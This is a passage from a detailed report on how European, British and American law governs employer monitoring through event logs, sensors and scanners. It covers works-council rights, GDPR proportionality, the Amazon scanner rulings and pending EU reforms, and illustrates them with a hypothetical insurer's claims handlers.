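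The technology was more intrusive than an event log. Workers wore sensors, and others stood around the building, each producing 3,000 to 4,000 data points per second. An AI program recognised movements such as walking, bending or lifting and turned them into figures on walking distances, waiting times and awkward postures. The technology could have monitored workers in real time.

Management first presented the project to the central works council, whose IT committee examined the software and the planned measurements. The analytics firm commissioned a report from an independent data protection officer. Four sites then tested the system, each with its local works council's consent, so that both sides could learn how it worked before signing an agreement. The final agreement made participation voluntary, allowed only anonymous use of the data and banned measurements during breaks. It also banned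 real-time monitoring of individuals, which the software made possible.

The results largely matched the promise. The company rearranged its floors to shorten walking routes, bought packaging machines for places where work piled up, and installed new racks where people bent down too often. Krzywdzinski and colleagues attribute this focus on the process to the talks with the works council and local managers. But they studied only one company, and its central production managers had no plan at the start to cut jobs or raise individual targets, so they cannot show what would have happened without a council. Their comparison with British and American studies, which more often found pressure on performance, supports their explanation but does not prove it.

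Even so, workers called themselves "lab rats" and doubted that management would leave the data alone. Process engineers reported that distrustful workers repeatedly left the sensors off, removed them or deliberately worked more slowly. The workers who did cooperate did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. Few of them understood why the company needed the measurements.

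The agreement also did not address workers' exclusion from the analysis, which Krzywdzinski and colleagues found more troubling than surveillance. Engineers, data specialists and local managers interpreted the figures and designed the improvements. Before the sensors, managers had depended more on workers' knowledge of their own jobs. The researchers conclude that the system concentrated knowledge in the hands of management and weakened workers, although it monitored none of them individually. They advise employee representatives to negotiate about who takes part in the analysis, as well as about privacy and performance monitoring. At the insurer, that might mean a right for claims handlers to see the process map and explain the two-day gap before anybody acts on it.

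### Dutch, Austrian, Italian and French rules

The Dutch rule comes closest to the German one. Under the Works Councils Act, an employer needs the works council's consent for systems that are "aimed at or suitable for" observing employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. The Dutch statute explicitly covers systems that are merely suitable for monitoring, whereas German judges had to interpret their statute to cover them. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission instead.

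In Austria, the works council's power depends on how intrusive the control is. *Austria* (2023), by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, explains that an employer needs the council's consent for control measures that affect human dignity, and that using them without a works agreement is unlawful. Many systems that process employees' personal data also need consent, but in those cases an arbitration board can replace it. An Austrian employer therefore cannot proceed in the more serious cases if the council refuses, whereas a German employer can always go to conciliation. An earlier Eurofound report found that Austrian works councils often made little use of their rights because they lacked the expertise.

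Italian law covers tools that merely make it possible to monitor workers from a distance. An employer may install them only for organisational needs, safety or the protection of company property, and must first reach an agreement with the union representatives or obtain a permit from the labour inspectorate. Since 2015, the law has exempted tools that employees use to do their work. A claims system fairly clearly falls under that exemption, but software that analyses the system's records is harder to classify because the claims handlers do not use it.

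In France the employer has to inform and consult the elected staff committee before introducing technology that can monitor employees, but does not need its consent. In February 2025 the judicial court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of several AI applications because the company had begun a pilot before the consultation was over. The court regarded the pilot as a first use of the tools and rejected the argument that it was only a trial. The ruling could only delay the project, since the committee could not stop it after giving its opinion.

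### Does the rule cover too much?

Employers object that the German rule applies to nearly everything. Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications allow conclusions about their users' performance or behaviour. It gives no source, but the figure is plausible, because most office software has logins and records who changed what. According to Ius Laboris, employers who are unsure submit every new program to the works council to be safe. Some councils associate digital projects with job losses and delay them, and the employer pays for the courts and the conciliation committees.

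Industry has made this point for years. Bitkom (2021), the association of Germany's digital industry, asked for a reform to limit no. 6 to its actual purpose and speed up conciliation. Bitkom (2023) told the Bundestag that the parties should be able to conclude works agreements by email. Employers complained again in September 2026 that co-determination was too slow and sometimes went too far, according to Tageblatt's *Arbeitgeber* (2026).

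The lawyers at Ius Laboris add a more principled criticism. The Federal Labour Court says that co-determination protects workers from disproportionate monitoring that no legitimate interest of the employer justifies, yet it never weighs that interest when it decides whether the rule applies. An attendance spreadsheet for a small office is therefore subject to the same test as a program that records every click.

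Section 87(1) no. 6 decides only whether the employer and the works council must negotiate. They, or the conciliation committee, then decide how strict the conditions should be. For a spreadsheet, these can fit on half a page. Ius Laboris itself recommends a framework works agreement on IT, which settles the general conditions once so that the parties do not have to start again with every program.

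A narrower test would also exclude the software at issue here. If the rule covered only tools that the employer intends to use for monitoring, a company could truthfully describe its project as process improvement and load the user IDs without asking anyone. Workers would have to prove an intention that may not exist yet. Exempting only trivial tools would be a more modest change that excludes the spreadsheet but can still cover an event log capable of ranking eight handlers.

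The complaint about delay is harder to dismiss, though employers' lawyers and associations complain about delay more readily than they measure it. Part of the problem may lie elsewhere in the Act. The Bundestag's research service noted in 2021 that no. 6 explicitly covers monitoring technology, while the Act has no express rule for other uses of digital technology. A works council worried about jobs therefore has a reason to argue about monitoring, where its rights are strongest. Faster conciliation would address the complaint without changing which tools the rule covers.

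The economist Gabriel Burdin and co-authors found in a survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces that those with employee representation, such as works councils, were more likely to use digital monitoring than those without. Larger workplaces have more of both, so the researchers also compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which national law provides for representatives, and the difference remained. This suggests that works councils and similar bodies do not mainly block technology.

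They suggest that representatives reassure workers that the employer will not use the data to punish them, so workers resist less and the employer's investment pays off. That would fit the logistics company, where distrust spoiled the measurements until trust in the works council solved the problem. The survey does not show how long the negotiations took or what conditions the representatives obtained. It does suggest that co-determination rarely keeps monitoring technology out of a company, so workers' protection depends on the terms their representatives negotiate.

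## The view that measuring individuals is lawful if proportionate

Many workers have no works council, and the rest depend on what theirs negotiated, but data protection law covers both groups. In the European Union, that law does not forbid employers to measure individual workers. Employers and many of the courts that have heard such cases hold that measurement is lawful if it is proportionate, meaning that it suits a legitimate aim, is necessary to reach it and does not burden the worker excessively. On this view, the insurer does nothing wrong merely by looking at handlers A and B separately, but it has to justify what it measures, in how much detail, and how long it keeps the results.

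### The employer's case

An employer pays for work under an employment contract, and it can hardly tell whether it is getting that work without looking. Middel cites rulings from 1986 and 1995 in which the German Federal Labour Court let employers use staff data to pay wages and to exercise their own rights, such as giving instructions and checking performance. When the German parliament added a rule on employee data to the Federal Data Protection Act in 2009, the explanatory notes described the rule as merely summarizing this case law.

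An employer may also need individual figures in court. In 2003 the Federal Labour Court explained that an employer who dismisses someone for persistently low output has to compare that person's results over a long period with the average of comparable colleagues. The employee can then explain the gap. The insurer would need data on both handlers to make this comparison, and Handler B could then point to the complex claims.

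Other processes need individual data every day. To prevent fraud, an insurer may require different people to approve a repair and book the invoice, and it can only check this by comparing user IDs. It may also let junior handlers approve repairs only up to a certain sum.

German constitutional law limits this right to check. In a 1983 case about a planned census, the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who may know and use their personal data. According to Middel, the Federal Labour Court applies this right to employment by allowing an intrusion only as far as is absolutely necessary for the purposes of the employment relationship. An employer may therefore check performance, but it has to justify how closely it does so.

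### The tests in the GDPR

The GDPR splits proportionality into separate tests, and the employer must pass all of them and be able to prove it. The requirement to prove compliance later led to a large fine for Amazon in France.

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and Article 6 lists six. Consent is a weak basis at work because it counts only if the person gives it freely, which the European data protection authorities consider unlikely between an employee and an employer. If seven of eight claims handlers agree to a recording, for example, the team leader knows who refused. Employees may also withdraw their consent at any time, which would leave gaps in the data. German law accepts consent in some cases, such as when the employee gains an advantage from it. The consent box in Celonis' task mining program therefore does not guarantee that the recording is lawful.

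A second legal basis covers data that the employer needs to carry out the contract. The EU Court of Justice reads this strictly, so it covers payroll data but is unlikely to cover a speed ranking. Most employers therefore rely on their legitimate interests. They must name the interest and show that they need the data to pursue it and that the worker's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The worker may object, and the employer then needs compelling reasons to continue.

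Under purpose limitation, the employer must also state specific purposes when it collects the data. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of wording that is usually too vague. If the employer later wants to use the data for something else, Article 6(4) sets out how to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The employer must consider the link between the two, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

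Suppose the insurer's system records who approved each repair so that the company can settle claims and trace mistakes. Searching these records for waiting times easily passes the Article 6(4) test, since the aim is still to settle claims, the result concerns no individual, and the insurer can remove the user IDs. Ranking the handlers does much worse. They could not have refused to log in, the result may affect their pay or jobs, and the insurer has to decode the IDs to identify them. In the insurer's favour, the records contain no especially sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. Two lawyers could still disagree about the ranking, because Article 6(4) assigns no weights to its five factors.

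The insurer can avoid the problem by announcing that it will also use future records for appraisals, provided it has a lawful basis for doing so. Purpose limitation therefore protects workers better against data drifting into new uses than against an open decision to monitor them. The rule is also easy to overlook with an analytics agent, because a manager can put the data to a new use by typing a question, without noticing that the purpose has changed.

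Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, so the insurer has to leave out the user ID when it looks for waiting times. It does need the ID to balance workloads, but probably not two years of entries with exact times. A related rule limits how long it may keep the entries.

The employer must tell workers what it collects and why, and must tell them again before it uses the data for a new purpose. Workers can also ask for a copy of their data. If the insurer has stored B's average, even in a manager's chat history with the agent, B can normally ask to see it.

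Finally, the employer must carry out an impact assessment before it begins any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the system, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures against them. In 2017 the European authorities published nine warning signs and advised that processing that shows two of them usually needs an assessment. The signs include scoring people, monitoring them systematically and handling data about employees, so an agent that can rank claims handlers would normally need an assessment.

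### The Bărbulescu criteria

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, has developed its own test. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned private use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and then confronted him. When he denied any private use, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

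In January 2016 a chamber of the Strasbourg court found, by six votes to one, that Romania had not violated his right to private life. The court's Grand Chamber reversed this in September 2017 by eleven votes to six. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts should examine:

- whether the employer told the employee clearly and in advance that it might monitor, and how;
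- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- what legitimate reasons the employer had, with stronger reasons needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared aim;
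- what safeguards the employee had.

The Romanian courts had not established, among other things, whether the company had warned Bărbulescu before it began to monitor him.

Event logs do fairly well on some of these points because they record the steps of the work, not the content of private messages. They do worse on extent because they cover everyone's work all the time. The question about the declared aim is most relevant to drift. If a manager looking for slow claims finds a slow handler and acts against the handler, the manager is using the results for an aim the insurer never announced.

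The criteria do not always require prior notice. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber applied them to hidden cameras in a supermarket and found no violation. The manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft, and the cameras covered only the tills and ran for ten days. Slow work would be a much weaker reason to monitor workers secretly.

### National rules and works agreements

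Article 88 of the GDPR allows more specific rules for employment, set by member states or by collective agreements between employers and employee representatives. Germany set such rules in section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which lets employers process staff data when necessary for the employment relationship.

The EU Court of Justice undermined that section in March 2023, in a case about teachers in the state of Hesse (C-34/21). The state had streamed lessons by video during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the teachers' staff council argued that this required each teacher's consent. Hesse relied on a state law with almost the same wording as section 26. The court held that a "more specific" national rule must contain measures that protect workers' dignity and rights, with particular attention to matters such as monitoring at work, and cannot merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions.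 Courts must disregard a rule that falls short, unless it can serve as a legal basis under the GDPR's general provisions.

DFN (2023), the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, reported the ruling and commented that German employee data protection was hanging in the balance. The ruling affected most private employers less than this suggests, because they can rely directly on Article 6, which also requires necessity and a balance of interests. Germany has not passed a new law to fill the gap. LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of the data protection commissioner for the state of Lower Saxony, includes a chapter on the wait for rules for the digital world of work.

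The court applied a similar standard to works agreements in December 2024 (C-65/23). A German company testing the personnel system Workday had copied employee records to its American parent company. A works agreement allowed it to send details such as names and work telephone numbers, but it also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee sued for €3,000. The court held that a works agreement must comply with the whole GDPR, including the rules on lawful basis and data minimisation, and that judges must fully review whether the processing is necessary. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for the loss of control over the data.

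The company had argued that courts should leave works councils and employers some discretion because they know their workplace better than a judge does. The ruling lets them choose which safeguards to adopt, but they cannot agree to data processing that the employer does not need. If the insurer's works council approved a ranking of handlers in return for a pay rise, handler B could still challenge the ranking in court.

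### Amazon's scanners in Winsen

Judges and regulators differ widely on how much measurement an employer needs, even at the same company. In Amazon's warehouse at Winsen, near Hamburg, workers scan every item they move. DFN's *Datenschutz Geburtstagsfolge* (2023) explains that the scanner records which product the worker puts into which basket or shelf, and that software then links each step to the worker's profile.

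The data protection commissioner for Lower Saxony prohibited Amazon from continuously collecting minute-by-minute figures on each worker's output and quality, and from using them for profiles, feedback meetings and process analysis. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Hannover administrative court overturned the ban.

Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 138* (2023) reports that the court's reasoning started from the pace of the work, with 1,700 to 2,200 people dispatching about 153 packages a minute. An order has to reach the carrier within about four hours, and a ten-minute blockage holds up some 1,500 packages. Supervisors therefore need live figures to move people to wherever goods are piling up, and the court saw no less intrusive way to achieve this.

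The court also accepted using the data to identify who needed training and to give feedback, and thought feedback based on aggregated figures would help neither the workers nor the company. It allowed Amazon to keep performance data for three months and feedback history for up to a year. The judges decided that the scanners did not put workers under permanent pressure. The current and former chairs of the works council testified that every employee knew the work depended on the tracking data.

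The argument about blockages is strong, but it justifies only the live figures. A supervisor who moves a packer at 10:15 does not need that packer's figures from ten weeks ago. The rest of the judgment depends on the much less obvious claim that feedback works only with detailed individual data. The works council's support shows that the scanners were not a surprise, but the chairs could not speak for how every worker experienced them.

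Barbara Thiel, then the commissioner, responded that workers' personality rights outweigh business interests, according to the title of LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023). She appealed, according to CORRECTIV's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*, so the judgment did not settle the matter. LfD Niedersachsen's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, still listed the warehouse under a heading that called its employee data protection inadequate.

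Heuking, a law firm, calls the court's standard "extremely generous" and warns other employers against relying on it. The labour courts have been stricter, for example in the Federal Labour Court's 2017 ruling on workload statistics at an insurer. Amazon's reasons would not apply to an insurance office where claims take 32 days, because there is time to look for a bottleneck without live figures on individual workers.

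### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, took the opposite view of the same technology. In November 2019 it inspected Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, and on 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon reported 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, and any interruptions.

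The dispute centred on three indicators and on how long Amazon kept the data. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the appeal on 23 December 2025:

| Practice | What Amazon recorded | CNIL (2023) | Council of State (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the one before | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Idle time | No scan for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
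| Latency | Scanner pauses of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Storage | All indicators for every worker, for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |
| Fine | | €32 million | €15 million |

CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that Amazon's business can justify the use of scanners. CNIL objected that the three indicators let the company watch each worker to the second and could force people to explain every interruption, however short, although Amazon had plenty of other live data for ensuring quality and safety. When it set the fine, it also counted the constant pressure on several thousand people against the company.

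Amazon replied that it used the idle-time figure to find faults in the supply chain. According to SecurityWeek, it still promised to switch off the warning for fast scans and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to thirty. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported Amazon's appeal in March 2024.

The Council of State looked at what each indicator did in practice. According to PPC Land's account of the judgment, *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the warning for fast scans applied to only one of four kinds of task and flagged possible storage errors, so it did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. The idle-time figure appeared only after more than ten minutes without a scan and did not affect statutory breaks. The court read the latency indicator more narrowly than the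 CNIL had, as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, adds that the three indicators did not excessively restrict workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

Amazon lost on data storage because it could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days to reassign, advise or evaluate workers. The court called this serious negligence. The remaining fine also reflects breaches that Amazon did not contest, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and to secure its video surveillance software adequately.

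The French and German judges agreed that Amazon may measure individuals in real time, but disagreed about keeping the results. The Hannover court had let Amazon keep them for three months. The difference seems to come mainly from how much proof each court demanded. For the Hannover court, it was enough that detailed records improved feedback and training, whereas the Council of State wanted a reason for keeping each indicator for the full period. The French approach fits the GDPR better, because the regulation puts the burden of proof on the employer.

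Even the CNIL did not ask Amazon to stop producing figures on individuals. It suggested that weekly statistics on each employee would be enough for appraisals and training. Workers would then not have to explain a particular ten minutes, but a weekly average can mislead as much as a daily one. Handler B would still look slow next to A, because proportionality limits how much an employer may know about its workers but does little to make its comparisons fair.

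### Screenshots in a property company

The CNIL's next major case was much closer to office work. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for using monitoring software on its employees' computers. The CNIL did not name the company and took its small size into account when setting the fine.

The program registered inactivity whenever an employee had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of three to fifteen minutes. The company could deduct this time from the employee's salary unless the employee justified it or worked extra to make up for it. The program also took screenshots at similar intervals, and these could capture private emails or passwords. Cameras continuously filmed the staff in their workspace and recorded sound.

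The CNIL found that the software's count of inactive minutes was not a reliable record of working time, because employees do not touch the keyboard while they are in meetings or on the phone to clients. A measure that is unsuitable for its aim fails the proportionality test at the first step, so there is no need to weigh interests. The company had also informed its staff inadequately, had carried out no impact assessment, and let several people share an administrator account.

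The same mistake is easy to make with process data, because the gap between two log entries is no more reliable as a measure of working time. The court allowed the Amazon indicators partly because it accepted that they measured something real, such as a scanner that was not scanning, and that Amazon used them to look for errors and delays. At the property company, by contrast, the figure directly affected employees' pay.

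### When unlawful data still count in court

An employer that breaks these rules may have to pay a fine, but it may still be able to use its evidence in court. German courts have no general rule against using unlawfully gathered data. They ask whether using it would itself violate the employee's constitutional rights. ntv's *Unzulässig überwacht* (2026) quotes a saying that sums up the employers' side, "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz", meaning that data protection is not meant to protect wrongdoing.

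The leading case is the Federal Labour Court's ruling of June 2023, which also decided that a works agreement cannot ban evidence. A foundry worker claimed pay for an extra shift. After an anonymous tip, his employer checked the footage from a camera at the gate and concluded that he had left before the shift began. The worker argued that the company had kept the footage for too long. The court held that even if it had, he could not use data protection law to exclude the footage, because the camera was visible and the employer accused him of deliberately breaking his contract. The footage would be excluded only if the open surveillance itself seriously violated his fundamental rights.

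The same court has ruled against secret monitoring without good grounds for suspicion. In July 2017 it rejected evidence from a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke, which an employer had installed on a web developer's computer. The developer had admitted to some private use during working hours, but the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct when it installed the program, and the court did not uphold the dismissal. Similarly, *Personaldatenschutz*, earlier guidance from the Lower Saxony regulator, LfD Niedersachsen, says that under a 2016 ruling an employer may use cameras over shop tills for a limited time to solve a suspected crime, but not simply to prevent crime.

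French courts were stricter for a long time, but the Court of Cassation moved closer to the German position in December 2023. It now admits even evidence that an employer obtained unfairly, if the employer cannot prove its case without that evidence and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to that aim.

In the insurer's case, a German court would probably admit log entries that show fraud by a handler, even if the insurer should have deleted them. It is less certain that a court would admit B's average, because working slowly is rarely a deliberate breach of contract and the foundry ruling dealt with deliberate conduct. A judge who admitted the figure would still have to consider what kind of claims B handled.

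### The Digital Omnibus

The rules may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published a package of amendments to EU digital law, according to the German law firm BRANDI (2026). The package includes the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. The European Parliament was still discussing the Omnibus in mid-November 2026, according to Turki (2026), in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society organisations oppose it as a covert attack on Europe's digital protections.

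For workers, the most important change concerns the right to ask for a copy of their data. At present they don't have to give a reason, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in the case of a patient who wanted dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. Under the proposal, an employer could refuse a request that serves purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for a dispute at work. If B asked for the ranking to contest a poor appraisal, the insurer could try to refuse on that ground.

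The European Trade Union Institute commissioned a study of the proposed rules' effects because the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec took four past cases in which workers or authorities had acted successfully against the misuse of data at work, and examined how each might have gone under those rules. In one, six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information on how the platform allocated rides, set prices and rated drivers. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose some of this. They conclude that such a result would be harder to obtain under the proposed rules, because drivers might have to word their requests more precisely, challenge refusals and pay for legal help, while the company held all the records.

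A trade union institute has an interest in this conclusion, and applying new rules to old cases cannot show how judges would interpret those rules. Judges might well decide that a worker who wants to know how an employer rates them has a data protection purpose, whatever else the worker plans to do with the answer. But the worker would have to go to court to find out, and many would give up after the first refusal. Workers without a works council would lose most, because requesting their own data is often their only way to learn that an employer has measured them.

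The Commission's original text would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. This would make little difference to the insurer, which can identify U17 from its staff list. But a software vendor that stores the coded log without that list could argue that the GDPR no longer applied to its own use of the data.

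Germany's data protection authorities have also criticised the Omnibus. According to LfD Niedersachsen, they proposed instead to relieve small and medium-sized companies and place more responsibility on the manufacturers of IT products. For process analytics, that could make the vendor, and not only the insurer, answerable for software that ranks workers by default.

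## The view that privacy law is not enough

The GDPR governs what the insurer does with data about its claims handlers, but not how many claims it expects them to close. Some labour lawyers and trade unions therefore argue that data protection does not cover much of what workers have to fear from process analytics, however strictly the courts apply it. They want labour law, which regulates working conditions directly, to set limits.

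Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. In their view, lawmakers did not design privacy law to protect workers' rights or to give workers a collective say over technology. Notifying workers doesn't solve this, because those who hear of a system shortly before its installation can no longer change much. They want collective bargaining to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design.

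### A lawful target that nobody can meet

Suppose the insurer deletes every user ID from its event log and keeps only the working time per claim for the whole department. Half the claims are simple and take 10 minutes, and the other half take 40, so the average is 25. A handler working at that average can close 19 claims in an eight-hour day, and the insurer makes 19 the daily target.

The insurer then buys software that settles the simple claims automatically. The handlers receive only complex claims, which take 40 minutes each, so they can close 12 a day. If the target stays at 19, a handler needs almost 13 hours to meet it.

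The GDPR does little about this. An average for a large department is normally not personal data, so the insurer can calculate the target without the GDPR applying. The GDPR applies once the insurer checks which handlers meet the target, but it mainly requires the insurer to have a good reason for the check, tell the staff and delete the figures in time. It also requires fairness, so a lawyer could argue that judging people against an impossible target is unfair processing. Even if a court agreed, it would forbid that use of the data and leave the target in place.

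Aloisi and De Stefano describe a less extreme case, in which employers expect more output because AI supposedly makes workers more efficient. Meanwhile, the workers spend time checking unreliable results and correcting errors. An event log may not show this work, because much of it happens between the logged steps.

### What employers can do without names

Christl calls detailed monitoring of individuals "clearly problematic", but argues that knowledge drawn from everyone's combined data also shifts power towards the employer. At the insurer, a process map might show how experienced handlers settle a difficult claim, and the company could then require everyone to follow the same fixed steps. The handlers would lose discretion. They would also have less bargaining power over pay, because the insurer could more easily outsource their work. Christl adds that employers may cite "objective" data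 to justify arbitrary decisions.

Christl based the study on software documentation and other company sources, which show what employers can do with the software but not how often they do it. The same analysis can also help workers. The logistics company with the motion sensors used it to shorten walking routes, though its managers also came to depend less on workers' knowledge. The effect on workers therefore depends largely on who decides what to change after the analysis, which is why Aloisi and De Stefano emphasize bargaining.

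German co-determination covers only part of this problem, because the works council's right under section 87(1) no. 6 depends on whether the software can monitor employees. If the insurer removes the user IDs so thoroughly that nobody can identify a handler, the council may have only weaker rights to information and consultation, even though the handlers' jobs could change just as much.

### The Platform Work Directive

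The EU has one law that goes further than privacy, the Platform Work Directive, but it applies only to digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on that day the European Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively".

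The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor or evaluate them, and which make or support decisions about their work, pay or accounts. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the worker is not working, or use personal data to predict whether the worker will join a union.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation of a significant decision and ask the platform to review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives.

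The rule most relevant to the impossible target bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their physical or mental health. Under a similar rule, an inspector could ask whether 19 complex claims a day is too many, even if the insurer had handled the data perfectly.

The insurer's claims handlers cannot rely on these safeguards. The directive defines a digital labour platform as a business that provides a service at least partly through a website or app, at a customer's request, and organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service. The business must also use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. An insurer may use such systems and sell through an app, but it sells insurance cover rather than its handlers' labour. Pape (2026) confirms in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members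 of the European Parliament, that the safeguards cover only people who work for platforms. A platform courier can therefore insist that a human decides about a suspension, while a claims handler must look to general employment law and the GDPR's narrower rules on automated decisions.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission may close part of this gap with the Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September 2025. The European Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, so on 17 December 2025 it adopted a resolution asking the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management. According to Pape, the directive should guarantee transparency, human oversight, and information and consultation for workers, and should protect their autonomy and mental health.

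The plans remain vague. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the chapter on algorithmic management aims to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Pape adds that the Commission could simplify administrative duties and clarify how the EU rules fit together. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, August 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

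The consultation of employers' organisations and unions ended on 28 September 2026. At the end of November the Commission had still not adopted a proposal, although Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would in early December. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, handlers A and B would have new rights in late 2031.

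Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to set minimum standards for every sector. It would cover tools whether or not they count as AI, since the EU's AI Act leaves out simpler software. Workers and their representatives would learn which systems the employer uses and which data and criteria shape important decisions. Employers would have to assess the risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system and throughout its use, and suspend it if it caused harm. They would remain responsible for software bought from a vendor, so an insurer could not excuse a harmful ranking by saying that the program produces it by default. The vendor would also be accountable for the software's flaws.

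### The United Kingdom

British workers have no works council that can delay new software. Under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, 2% of a company's workforce can ask the employer to set up consultation arrangements, but few other rules give staff a say over routine technology purchases. Unions that the employer recognises can negotiate about monitoring.

British law mostly becomes useful to a worker after something has gone wrong. Under data protection law, which still largely follows the GDPR, a worker can contest a decision with serious effects made by software alone and ask for a human to step in. An employer that dismisses a handler must have a fair reason and follow a fair procedure. Handler B could therefore tell an employment tribunal about the complex claims, but only after losing the job.

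The governing Labour Party had promised in its Plan to Make Work Pay to subject surveillance technology to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, is more cautious. It offers three options and treats doing nothing as a possible outcome:

| Option | What would change | Main weakness, according to the government |
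|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice | Tribunals could adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored the code | No new right to sue, and no duty to consult |
| Duty to consult and negotiate | Employers would have to talk to unions or elected representatives before adopting monitoring technology | Burden on employers, especially small ones |
| Guidance | Employers would get practical advice | Little effect on employers who already ignore good practice |

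According to the British Retail Consortium's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, the government had first planned to present the code as its lead proposal. Under the code, a handler who won £8,000 for unfair dismissal could receive up to £10,000 if the insurer had unreasonably failed to explain how it used the log. But a handler whose manager only stopped offering good projects would probably have no legal claim, and so no award for the code to increase.

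The duty to consult comes closest to what Aloisi and De Stefano want. But it would not require an agreement, and the likely remedy would be a payment to the workers, not a ban on the technology. A German works council can ask a court to stop the software.

Drift in how a tool is used would be hard to catch under any duty that applies when an employer introduces the tool. The UK government points out that existing consultation rules suit single events such as mass redundancies, while monitoring technology often arrives through pilots, updates and gradual extensions. If the insurer consulted its staff properly about process mining in 2027, and a manager asked the analytics agent about handler B in 2028, the insurer would not have introduced anything new. The government's draft principles do warn employers against "scope-creep", and suggest that combined or anonymised data would usually be enough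 to study overall productivity.

### The United States

American workers have less protection, because most private employers can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the dismissal is discriminatory or breaks a contract or another specific law. An employer can therefore usually dismiss someone over a slow ranking without having to justify it to a tribunal. The main federal law on electronic surveillance, passed in 1986, restricts the interception of communications, with broad exceptions for consent and ordinary business use. It hardly affects an employer that analyses entries in its own claims system.

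Under President Joe Biden, federal officials tried to extend older laws to cover monitoring. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise, proposed that the board presume a violation where an employer's monitoring would tend to deter reasonable employees from acting together. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told employers that the rules on credit reports also applied to scores about workers that they bought from outside companies. Employers would have needed workers' consent to obtain such scores, and workers could have disputed them. Officials under President Donald Trump withdrew both the proposal and the guidance in 2025. The underlying statutes did not change, but workers lost the agencies' support for reading them this way.

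The states have gone further, though mostly on narrower points:

| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Delaware and New York notice laws | Require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring | In force since 1998, 2001 and May 2022 |
| California warehouse quota law | Requires written quotas and bans those that prevent breaks or safe work | In force since January 2022 |
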